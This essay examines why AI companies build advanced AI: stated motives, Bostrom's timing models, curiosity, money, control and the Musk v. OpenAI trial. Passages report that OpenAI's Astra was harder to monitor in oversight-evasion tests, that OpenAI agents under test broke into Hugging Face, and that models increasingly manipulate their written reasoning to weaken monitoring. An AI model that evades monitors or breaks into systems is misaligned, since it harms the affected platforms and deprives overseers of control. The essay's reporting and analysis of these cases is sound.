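# Why people build advanced AI: profit, competition, and the claim that someone will build it anyway

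## Who is building advanced AI, and the reasons they give

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically valuable or intellectual work, though each company defines it slightly differently. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, are trying to build one or both. Those that train the most capable models of their time are called frontier developers. Several of their leaders say publicly that the technology could be catastrophic, but they keep building it. Outsiders had long asked why, and in September 2026 people inside the companies were asking too.

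On 3 September OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model called GPT-6 Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI had used more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, for its largest training run so far. It rated Astra its first model to reach a "critical" level of cybersecurity skill, meaning it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI also acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight.

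Three days later OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards. Two days after Pachocki's statement, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said "We can't pause", because China would not. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported Bessent's remark and that a researcher, Jacob Coxon, was leaving Anthropic in protest. By the weekend Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for "pacing", which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it, according to *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* by Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations.

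### What OpenAI's chief scientist wrote

In his essay *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki worries about research that he himself directs at OpenAI. In mid-2023, a project called RLSlow produced the first results that convinced him OpenAI could scale up the training of reasoning models, which work through a problem in written steps before answering. He and a colleague spent that night at the office, trying to take in the prospect of machines meaningfully smarter than people within their lifetime. Three years later, he expects that progress could continue at this speed into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. OpenAI had not reached that point. In a companion post, which Fortune (2026) described, the company reported that more than half of the successful tasks that took its AI agents four to eight hours still needed a person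 to step in at least once.

Pachocki worries that nobody can be sure how such systems will act in situations their training did not cover. In the summer of 2026, he writes, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents followed a rule against manipulating people but went against the spirit of other values they had learned. OpenAI checks its models mainly by reading their written reasoning, which it tries not to reward or punish, so that a model gains nothing in training by hiding its aims there. Pachocki writes that this check is becoming less effective because the reasoning is now mixed with messages and tool use that OpenAI does have to supervise, the models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down.

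He still sees reasons to continue. Around 2017 OpenAI concluded that progress came mainly from computing power, and it sought much more than it had planned, believing this was "the only way for us to be at the frontier" and to influence how AGI affects the world. He thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is defence, because other AI will attack computer systems and perhaps help to design pathogens, and people will need powerful, aligned AI to protect themselves. He adds that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness". He also hopes for benefits such as new therapies and material abundance.

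Pachocki writes that OpenAI steers its research towards self-improvement because it sees no other way to remain at the frontier. He then denies that greatly speeding up the research is the right thing for the field to do collectively. These positions are consistent, since a course can be sensible for one company given what its rivals are doing and still be bad for everyone. But the argument relies heavily on the claims that the others would carry on regardless and that a place at the frontier would give OpenAI the influence it wants, and the essay mostly assumes both. The argument from defence is also weakened by the fact that the agents that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's own.

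### The developers and their announced purposes

DeepMind is the oldest of the main developers. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in 2010. In DeepMind's *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation* (2019), Hassabis described its mission as answering the world's biggest questions "by understanding and recreating intelligence itself". Google bought the company in 2014 and later merged it with the Google Brain team.

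OpenAI introduced itself on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit that would advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). Its backers, including Elon Musk, committed $1 billion. Anthropic, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, dates its founding to the beginning of 2021. In May of that year it gave its goal as research towards "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and their use in ways that benefit people (Anthropic, 2021). Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, announced xAI in July 2023. *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft* (Metz and McBride, 2023) reported that the company's mission was to "understand the true nature of the universe".

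Meta, then called Facebook, opened an AI research lab in 2013 to advance the science of AI in the open. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg reorganized the company's AI work as Meta Superintelligence Labs, with the aim of giving everyone a personal superintelligence. In China, researchers from Tsinghua University started Zhipu AI in 2019 to make machines think as people do. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund in 2023, says it pursues the mystery of AGI out of curiosity. Moonshot AI, founded the same year, says it seeks the best conversion of energy into intelligence. In 2025 Alibaba, a much older internet company, named AGI as the main goal of its AI work.

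### Six kinds of reason

Nobody on that list announced that their purpose was to get rich or to beat a rival, but those reasons do appear in interviews, product launches and speeches. Including them, the reasons for building advanced AI fall into roughly six kinds.

The reason AI developers give most often in public is benefit to humanity. Google DeepMind now describes its work as technology that could "improve billions of people's lives". Developers often cite curiosity too. xAI says it wants to understand the universe, and DeepMind's original mission mixes curiosity and benefit so closely that it is hard to tell which came first. Developers cite money least often. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found that only three of 72 projects gave profit as a goal, including the private company Xephor Solutions.

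People who cite power or control as a reason to build AI usually say they want to keep the technology out of worse hands. In May 2023 Musk told CNBC he worried that Microsoft "may be more in control" of OpenAI than OpenAI's leaders realised. Two months later he launched his own AI company. In *Elon Musk once said 'with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon'*, Pastis (2023) discusses that launch alongside a decade of Musk's warnings. Pastis also cites a blunter version of the motive, Vladimir Putin's prediction that the first country to create AI would gain world supremacy.

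Rivalry is the wish to be ahead of a particular competitor, which can be a company or a country. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that OpenAI introduced Astra by saying it surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models. Bessent's remark about China is an example of rivalry between countries.

Another reason people give is that advanced AI will arrive whatever any one person, company or country decides. Martin describes a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that if the technology is possible, somebody will sooner or later invent it. Unlike the other reasons, this one doesn't describe anything the builder wants. It is a prediction about what would happen if the builder chose otherwise. On its own it gives no one a reason to build AI, since plenty of things will happen without our help. Instead, it answers the objection that building AI is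 dangerous. If the danger is coming regardless, the builder adds little to it, and hopes of benefit, money or influence can then decide the matter. Pachocki's argument from defence relies on the claim in this way, because it assumes that someone else will build the hostile AI he wants to defend against.

### What AGI projects said in 2017 and 2020

The survey by Fitzgerald and colleagues updated Seth Baum's 2017 survey for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*. Both are now out of date. When they were written, Anthropic and xAI did not exist, and a team of a little over 100 people counted as one of the largest. But they are early attempts to find every AGI project in the world and record each one's stated purpose.

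Baum found 45 projects. The 2020 team, which also searched a database of start-ups and the code-sharing site GitHub, found 72 across 37 countries. A project could state more than one goal, and the team sorted the stated goals as follows.

| Stated goal | Projects |
| --- | --- |
| Benefit to humanity | 38 |
| Knowledge, or the intellectual achievement itself | 26 |
| Benefit to advanced biological or machine beings | 5 |
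| Profit | 3 |
| Benefit to ecosystems | 3 |
| Benefit to animals | 3 |
| No goal identifiable | 18 |

The goals that projects stated varied considerably by type of institution. Of the 45 projects in for-profit companies, 26 named benefit to humanity, while 12 of the 15 university projects named knowledge. Earlier writers on AGI had discussed military advantage and the builders' personal gain as possible goals, but no project stated either.

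Fitzgerald and colleagues think their count of three profit-seeking projects is probably too low, because they counted only explicit statements by the projects themselves. A firm that was plainly preparing to sell AGI as a product did not count as seeking profit unless it said so. Three companies explicitly rejected profit as a goal. The totals also give a hobbyist the same weight as DeepMind, and 30 of the 72 projects had about five full-time people or fewer. Humanitarian goals were more common than intellectual ones, the reverse of Baum's result, but this is weak evidence that developers' goals changed, since most of the difference came from a wider search that found more companies.

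The team also came across 39 other ventures that advertised a focus on AGI but showed little or no sign of working on it, which suggests that the label already had some marketing value.

Other parts of the 2020 report are now outdated. It described shared staff and joint projects as signs of a community working towards common goals, which might be able to avoid a risky race. It also found no public evidence that any military was pursuing AGI for major strategic ends. Six years later, a member of the US cabinet cited competition with China as the reason not to pause.

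### Motives, justifications and incentives

Surveys of this sort can record only stated motives, the reasons that people or companies give for acting. An operative motive is the reason that actually drives the act, and it shows when reasons conflict, as when the safer or kinder choice means giving something up. Often the reasons favor the same choice. A medical model that helps patients also earns money, so an observer can't tell from its release which mattered more to the company. Martin notes that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety concerns would delay the company's stock-market listing. That is some evidence that safety was an operative motive, since a delay can be expensive, but companies also put off listings for ordinary commercial reasons.

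The motive that moves someone to act is also different from a justification, which is what would make the act right. In March 2023, for example, Musk signed an open letter that warned of dire consequences from advanced AI and called for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than OpenAI's best. Dawn's *Elon Musk forms artificial intelligence company* (2023) reported that his own AI company had been formed several weeks before he signed. Musk later said he had not expected anyone to agree to the pause, according to Fortune (2023). Even if he signed because he wanted his competitors to pause while he caught up, the case for a pause would be just as strong, because it depends on how dangerous the systems were and whether six months would have helped.

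People with good motives can also make bad arguments. OpenAI's founders said they wanted to benefit humanity. They argued that a non-profit could concentrate on that goal because its research was free from financial obligations, and they expected to spend only a tiny fraction of their $1 billion in the next few years. The plan depended on frontier research staying cheap enough for donors to fund. According to Pachocki, the organisation had decided by about 2017 that it needed far more computing power than it had planned on. By 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues were listing it as part non-profit and part private corporation.

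Organisations face incentives, which are rewards and penalties that attach to a decision whatever the motives of the person in charge. In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above $1 trillion, and AI stocks fell in the days after the companies' leaders called for a slowdown. Martin argues that the market's reaction pulls the companies strongly away from slowing down, even if they sincerely believe they should. Knowing that Altman and Amodei cared only about humanity would therefore not be enough to predict what OpenAI or Anthropic would do.

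## The case that the benefits and the discovery are worth the risk

Dario Amodei's father, Riccardo, died in 2006 of a rare illness that was then about 50% fatal. Within four years a new treatment had made it 95% curable. Big Technology's *The making of Dario Amodei* (2025) traces much of his later career to that death. Amodei, who had been studying theoretical physics at Princeton, switched to biology. After his doctorate he worked at Stanford on proteins in and around tumours, and he came to see the problems as "beyond human scale". Understanding them would take hundreds or thousands of researchers, and AI seemed to him the only technology that could do their work. He joined an AI lab in 2014.

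Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. He mentions his father, and says he himself survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He thinks the risks are serious, but *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects the picture of AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with set odds of disaster. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train, test and hold back their models, and he believes good choices can make it very small.

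DeepMind's Demis Hassabis makes much the same case. He told Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, that AI might cure all diseases in ten years or so and help develop new sources of energy. He said he would be very worried about society if he did not know AI was coming, and he compared AI to the cavalry. OpenAI's Sam Altman expected even more in his 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, writing that fixing the climate, founding a space colony and discovering all of physics would eventually become commonplace.

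Hassabis also said that developers should go ahead only if the benefits "substantially outweigh" the risk of harm. In the same interview he said nobody yet knew enough about the risk of losing control of AI to put a number on it. It is hard to see how a developer could show that it meets this standard without knowing how large that risk is.

The medical promise rests partly on AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins and won Hassabis a share of a Nobel Prize. Fortune reported in February 2026 that more than three million researchers use its predictions. But knowing a protein's shape is only an early step toward a treatment. Isomorphic Labs, the Google company that Hassabis set up to design drugs with AlphaFold, still had its cancer drugs in preclinical testing at that point and hoped to begin clinical trials by the end of the year. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin,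 2026) reports that when Amodei told prospective investors in November that AI could cure cancer within a decade, the German politician Karl Lauterbach and other doctors called the timeline impossible. The case could survive a slower timetable, since a cure for cancer in 2050 would still be a very great good, but the urgency would be harder to defend.

### What a year's delay costs

Amodei's father would probably have lived if the research had gone a few years faster. The argument against delay applies the same reasoning to everyone. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence could prevent many of those deaths, each year without it means losing people who could have been saved, and anyone who wants to slow down should have to show that the extra safety is worth those lives.

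Suppose the world could launch superintelligence today or wait a year and use the time for safety research. The death toll and population in this table are real, but the two figures marked with an asterisk are made up for illustration.

| Quantity | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Deaths worldwide in a year | 62 million |
| Share that superintelligence would prevent* | 50% |
| Lives lost by waiting a year | 31 million |
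| People alive | 8.2 billion |
| Fall in the risk of human extinction from a year's safety work* | 1 percentage point |
| Lives saved by waiting, on average | 82 million |

With these numbers, waiting is clearly better. If a year of safety work lowered the risk by only 0.1 percentage points, waiting would save 8 million lives on average but lose 31 million, so launching would be better. The two options break even at a reduction of about 0.4 percentage points.

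The result depends mostly on how much a year's delay would reduce the risk. More optimistic assumptions about medicine would change it little, because even if superintelligence prevented every death, the break-even point would rise only to about 0.8 percentage points. The reduction in risk could plausibly be anything from nothing to several points, and nobody has a good way to measure it. The table doesn't include the total risk, which people argue about most. Someone who thinks AI has a 30% chance of killing everyone, and that another year of research wouldn't change this, has no reason in this calculation to prefer building it next year to building it today, though they may well have a reason to prefer that it never be built.

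### Bostrom's model

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work did a lot to make extinction from AI a serious subject, gives a much fuller version of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He argues that building superintelligence is more like having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than playing Russian roulette. He counts only the interests of people already alive.

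Bostrom's first model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People today have on average about 40 years left. He supposes that superintelligence would hold everyone's chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everybody, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. The limit is so high because the assumed gain in life expectancy is so large. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

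In his second model it is possible to wait. Safety work removes a constant fraction of the remaining risk each year, while people go on dying of ordinary causes. The best delay in years is

(1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p* is the risk of extinction if the launch happened today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are a person's yearly chance of dying before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. These are some of the delays given in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

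| Risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays come when safety improves at a moderate rate, because a short wait is enough if it improves very fast, and waiting achieves little if it hardly improves. Bostrom then adjusts the model in several ways. When he discounts future years of life by 3% a year, the top row of the table changes from "launch now" to "never" for starting risks of 50% and above. Giving extra weight to people who are worse off shortens the delay, because the old and the sick have less time to wait.

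He also distinguishes the time it takes to develop AGI from any pause before its wide release. Researchers would probably learn most about safety once they had the actual system to study, so a pause of months or a few years would be most useful then. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

One assumption in the model pushes the result strongly towards haste. Bostrom gives everyone a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, to get an average of 40 years of remaining life. In a population of 8.2 billion, that would mean about 205 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. Most people alive today are young enough to wait a decade with fairly little risk of dying. For a starting AI risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the table gives a best delay of eight months. With the real death rate of about 0.76%, the same formula gives roughly ten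 years. At a starting risk of 5%, launching at once is still best, so the correction doesn't refute the argument, but it changes the answer at risk levels that many people in the field take seriously.

The choice to count only existing people matters even more. Bostrom showed in 2003 that once the lives of future generations count too, very long delays can be right if they lower the risk of extinction. In the current paper, he leaves that perspective for later work and says his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. Others have been less careful with the analysis. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised the paper in his newsletter under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it" (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 445*).

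An earlier model, Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), supported taking less risk, though its results also worried Binder. It found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who valued their own survival would accept a higher risk.

### Curiosity

Hassabis has another, older reason to build AI, which is curiosity. He told Perrigo that he is a scientist first and has done everything in his life in pursuit of knowledge. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he describes being "haunted" since childhood by questions about time, gravity and consciousness, and finding nothing more thrilling than discovering something for the first time. AI may be a tool for answering those questions, and building it is also an experiment on what intelligence is.

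Curiosity can motivate people to build advanced AI even without a forecast that it will help cure cancer. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, gave the best-known description of this motive at a US security hearing in 1954. He said that when you see something that is "technically sweet", "you go ahead and do it", and you argue about what to do with it only after you have succeeded. He said it had been that way with the atomic bomb.

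Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, used to quote Oppenheimer when people asked how he could work on something so risky. At a 2015 meeting in London, reported in The New Yorker that year, he told Bostrom that he expected governments to use AI to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he was doing the research. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". In 2023 he left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers, and he told the New York Times that he no longer quoted Oppenheimer.

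Hinton's answer in 2015 is unusually good evidence that curiosity is a real motive, because it made him look worse than the usual arguments would have. It also fits the history. AI was mainly an academic subject until a few years ago, and when asked what it was for, researchers tended to give a vague list of medicines and materials, according to Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. Curiosity is weaker as a justification. Knowledge is valuable, but a researcher who wants to understand intelligence isn't usually allowed to risk other people's lives for it. Curiosity also gives little reason to hurry, unless the researcher wants to be the first to find out.

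### People who would welcome a successor

A small minority think it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to take over from humanity. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines our "mind children" in a 1988 book of that name. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), argued in a 2023 talk that AI will inevitably succeed humanity and that people should prepare for this and not fear it. Elon Musk has said that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called him a "speciesist" for putting humans ahead of digital minds.

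This view rests on the argument that a mind's value depends on what it can think, feel and achieve, and not on whether it is made of cells. Parents do not usually see it as a tragedy that their children will outlive and outdo them. If AI systems turned out to be wiser and happier than people, a future that belonged to them could be better than one that belonged to us.

For anyone who accepts this view, much of the loss in the calculations above disappears, because human extinction might lead to something better. But the argument works only if the successors have lives worth living, and nobody knows how to tell whether an AI system has any experience at all. An AI that killed everyone in pursuit of some arbitrary goal would hardly resemble a child, and the comparison with parenthood doesn't justify killing the parents. Bostrom's case doesn't depend on this view, since he counts the death of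 everyone alive as the worst outcome.

### Would narrower AI be enough?

Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced technology. He accepts that cures and longer lives would be good, but asks whether they require AGI or only AI, and whether having them sooner makes up for the risk. AlphaFold is a specialised system that cannot hold a conversation, write software or break into a computer. If systems like it could deliver most of the medical benefits, superintelligence would add only the rest, and waiting for it would lead to far fewer than 31 million deaths a year.

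Hassabis largely agrees with this. In Cleo Abram's interview *The hardest problem AI ever solved* (2026), he said that in his ideal world scientists would have worked together on AGI in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, and made sure they understood each step, which might have taken a decade or two longer. In the meantime, they would have built many more specialised systems like AlphaFold, which could have given humanity benefits such as cures for cancer.

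The reply is that AlphaFold solved a problem unusually well suited to it. Hassabis told Manyika that he looks for problems with a huge space of possible answers, a clear measure of success and enough data to learn from. Protein folding had all three, and the data included about 150,000 structures that biologists had worked out over decades. Much of medicine isn't like that, because someone has to decide which mechanism to study, make sense of contradictory results and think of the next experiment. Amodei wanted thousands of extra researchers for this work.

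How much specialised AI could do by itself is therefore an open question, but even partial success would weaken the case for hurrying. Bostrom points out that if specialised AI or ordinary research produced a treatment for ageing, people could reasonably wait much longer for superintelligence. He suggests it might make sense to launch it 50 years from now if everyone knew that age-related decline was about to slow by 90%.

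### The people who have not agreed

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) asks readers to imagine sitting in a taxi with two family members as a bridge begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Most people would refuse. Häggström points out that the driver at least asks his passengers, while Sam Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking.

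Nobody can avoid imposing some risk on others, so some level of risk must be acceptable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of human extinction a person would accept for the sake of AI, and puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

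In *Full speed ahead!*, his reply to Bostrom, Häggström notes that Bostrom's paper does not mention consent. Doctors need each patient's consent, but Häggström concedes that if every person on Earth had a veto, no project that affected many people could go ahead. He instead asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

A defender of building advanced AI can answer that delay also causes deaths, and that the people who would die have not agreed to wait. This has some force, particularly for the old and the sick. But most people think it is worse to expose someone to a new danger than to be slow in rescuing them from an old one, which is why a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient even when the odds are good. Bostrom's comparison with surgery is open to this objection because his patient decides for himself. His calculation shows at most that a person who shared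 all its assumptions would be wise to say yes.

### When speed and benefit come apart

Even someone who wants cures as soon as possible may not want AI companies to move as fast as they can. New drugs have to pass clinical trials, and for that reason Bostrom himself doubts that AI systems just short of AGI would lower death rates quickly. If the number of trials hospitals can run limits medical progress, releasing a better model earlier won't get treatments to patients any sooner.

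Competition also affects what the companies work on. Hassabis told Abram that after ChatGPT the field was locked into a "ferocious commercial pressure race". He saw advantages in this, because good uses also progress faster, the public gets used to AI in stages, and millions of users find faults that a company's own testers would miss. But it was not what he had dreamed of, and he had to divide his attention between consumer products and the specialised scientific systems he would have built first.

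In 2025 Amodei told Big Technology that it made him really angry when people called him a doomer who wanted to slow things down, because his father had died for lack of a faster cure. By September 2026 he did want to slow down, though he still thinks that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, and he has not withdrawn his forecast about disease. He now believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time to advance alignment. If he is right, weighing the deaths caused by delay against the risk of extinction favours waiting, at least for that long. The reduction in extinction risk needed to outweigh all the deaths that superintelligence could have prevented in one year is less than a percentage point.

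## Money, ownership and control as motives

Two months after Amodei called for pacing, Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders ended up with about $19.9 billion each and its 5,300 employees with roughly $44 million each on average, according to *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026). Someone might conclude from these sums that money explains why people build a technology they call dangerous.

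Money can drive AI development in several ways. People may want wealth for themselves. A company may also need so much capital that its investors decide how fast it moves, even if nobody in charge cares about being rich. And people may want ownership for the control it brings, either to run the technology themselves or to keep it from someone they distrust. These motives respond to different remedies. If a founder gave away every share, the company would still have to pay for its computers, and cheaper computers would not reassure a founder who feared what a rival would do with AGI.

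OpenAI is the best-documented case because Elon Musk's lawsuit against it made public years of its founders' emails, messages and private notes.

### OpenAI's route from charity to company

Musk doubted the non-profit form before OpenAI launched. In November 2015 he told Altman that an ordinary company with a parallel non-profit would probably work better, in an email that OpenAI (2024) later published in its defence. The founders still chose to launch OpenAI as a non-profit.

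By mid-2017, OpenAI's founders had a better idea of what the research would cost. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and leading researcher, told Musk that June that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly, and that a lab now needed a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before to be competitive. In July he asked to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000. That would cost at most $18 million over the next year, but he expected hardware spending to grow exponentially after that. He thought less than $10 billion of hardware might ultimately be enough to build AGI.

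In August an OpenAI system beat some of the world's best players at the video game Dota 2, and Musk wrote that night that this was "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step. He, Brockman and Sutskever already thought a non-profit might no longer be the right structure, but they couldn't agree on who should control its replacement. Musk asked for a majority of the shares and the job of chief executive. He also wanted to appoint four directors, with the other founders appointing three. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he expected his influence to shrink to about a quarter of the votes as the board grew. In September his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns.

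OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) adds that Musk said he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars and, when discussing succession, spoke of his children controlling AGI. Altman testified to the same wish in 2026, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. Those details come from Musk's opponents, but the demand for initial control is in his own email.

On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that one of OpenAI's goals was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". Musk worried that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create one. Sutskever and Brockman shared that worry, but thought it made no sense to respond with a structure in which Musk could become a dictator himself. They also had doubts about Altman, and asked him, "Is AGI truly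 your primary motivation?" Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others made a firm commitment to stay.

By January 2018 Musk thought OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". He wanted to attach it to his car company, Tesla, and when the others resisted he left the board. That December he wrote to them that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

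In March 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company under the non-profit's control. Investors could earn returns up to a fixed limit, and the board could cancel all the equity if safety required it. Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023. OpenAI has since turned the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation, the legal form Musk had registered for OpenAI in 2017. The non-profit still controls the company, and in January 2026 OpenAI valued the non-profit's stake at about $130 billion.

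### Brockman's journal and the trial

Musk's case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. He accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning the mission of a charity he had given $38 million to, and of profiting from it. His lawyers relied heavily on Brockman's private journal.

In a journal entry that Fortune (2026) dates to September 2017, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman called the moment "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and then asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI is now worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked him why he had not given most of it to the non-profit.

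Brockman had already said in a deposition that becoming a billionaire was a secondary motivation for him but that "it definitely mattered", according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman’s deposition* (2026). He also admitted that he had never given OpenAI the $100,000 he mentioned in an email asking others for donations.

How bad Brockman's entry looks depends partly on when he wrote it. Atkins (2026), in *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'*, reported that he wrote it days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a non-profit. That timing would make it look like a plan to profit from breaking his word. But according to Sherwood News, Brockman testified that he faced "a fork in the road" between giving Musk total control and raising capital as a for-profit. If Musk's terms were still being negotiated, Musk was bargaining for most of a for-profit OpenAI, and Brockman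 was asking what his own share might be worth. Sherwood News's date for the entry, August 2018, is hard to believe because Musk had left OpenAI by then.

The few lines Brockman wrote for himself are good evidence that money was one of his motives, because he had no reason to make it up. They are weaker evidence of how much the money mattered, since they are also about getting away from Musk.

Another entry, from 6 November 2017, was as damaging in court. Brockman wrote that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him", meaning Musk, and that converting it without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Musk's lawyers presented this as a guilty secret. OpenAI replied that Brockman and Sutskever were considering Musk's demand that they commit to the non-profit, and that they refused because they might not be able to keep the promise. The full notes support much of this. Brockman wrote that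 if they said they were committed and changed course three months later, "then it was a lie". But the notes also show he thought they were already deceiving Musk to some extent. He wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out", and that Musk would be correct to say they had not been honest with him. OpenAI created a for-profit without Musk sixteen months later, after he had left. It says he turned down its offers of shares.

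After three weeks of testimony, the jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the case. The jury decided only that question, as Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) explains, and made no finding on whether OpenAI had broken its charitable promises or why its founders acted as they did. Musk's lawyers said they would appeal.

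Page Hedley, whom Amodei had hired in 2017 as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, gave The New Yorker another account of that period in April 2026. Hedley had prepared a presentation on how OpenAI might avert an arms race, perhaps through a coalition of labs that would eventually work with an international body. He said Brockman kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" According to the magazine, Brockman suggested OpenAI might make money by getting rival governments, including China's and Russia's, to bid against each other. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described the aim as a prisoner's dilemma in which every country would have to fund OpenAI because refusing would be dangerous. Executives dropped the idea after several employees talked about quitting.

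OpenAI called this description of the discussions "ridiculous", according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*. Hedley was recalling conversations from nine years earlier, and Clark now helps run a competitor, but the magazine also drew on documents from the time. Even if their accounts are right, the money was for OpenAI, so the story is better evidence that Brockman wanted to win than that he wanted to be rich.

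### Keeping AGI out of the wrong hands

People started several of the companies now competing to build AGI because they feared the wrong person would control it. OpenAI's founders, afraid that a single company would monopolise the technology, saw their lab as an alternative to Google DeepMind. Several former employees told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with something so powerful. Some of these employees also mentioned personal conflicts between Altman and Amodei. Musk launched xAI in 2023, after failing to get control of OpenAI.

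Wanting to prevent an AGI dictatorship is a more respectable motive for starting an AI company than greed. If AGI would give its owner enormous power, it matters a great deal who the owner is. But this motive justifies a new company only if its founder is more trustworthy than the people already in the field. Every founder seems to reach that conclusion about themselves, and they can't all be right. Each new company also gives the existing ones another competitor to stay ahead of, so a founder with this motive may bring AGI closer.

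Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* reports that Anthony Aguirre, commenting on the trial, said power drives the industry and hardly anyone could believe "love of humanity" does. But outsiders can't easily tell these motives apart. A founder who wants to stop a tyrant and one who wants to be in charge both need a successful company of their own. Whether they give up control when they have the chance is better evidence of their motives.

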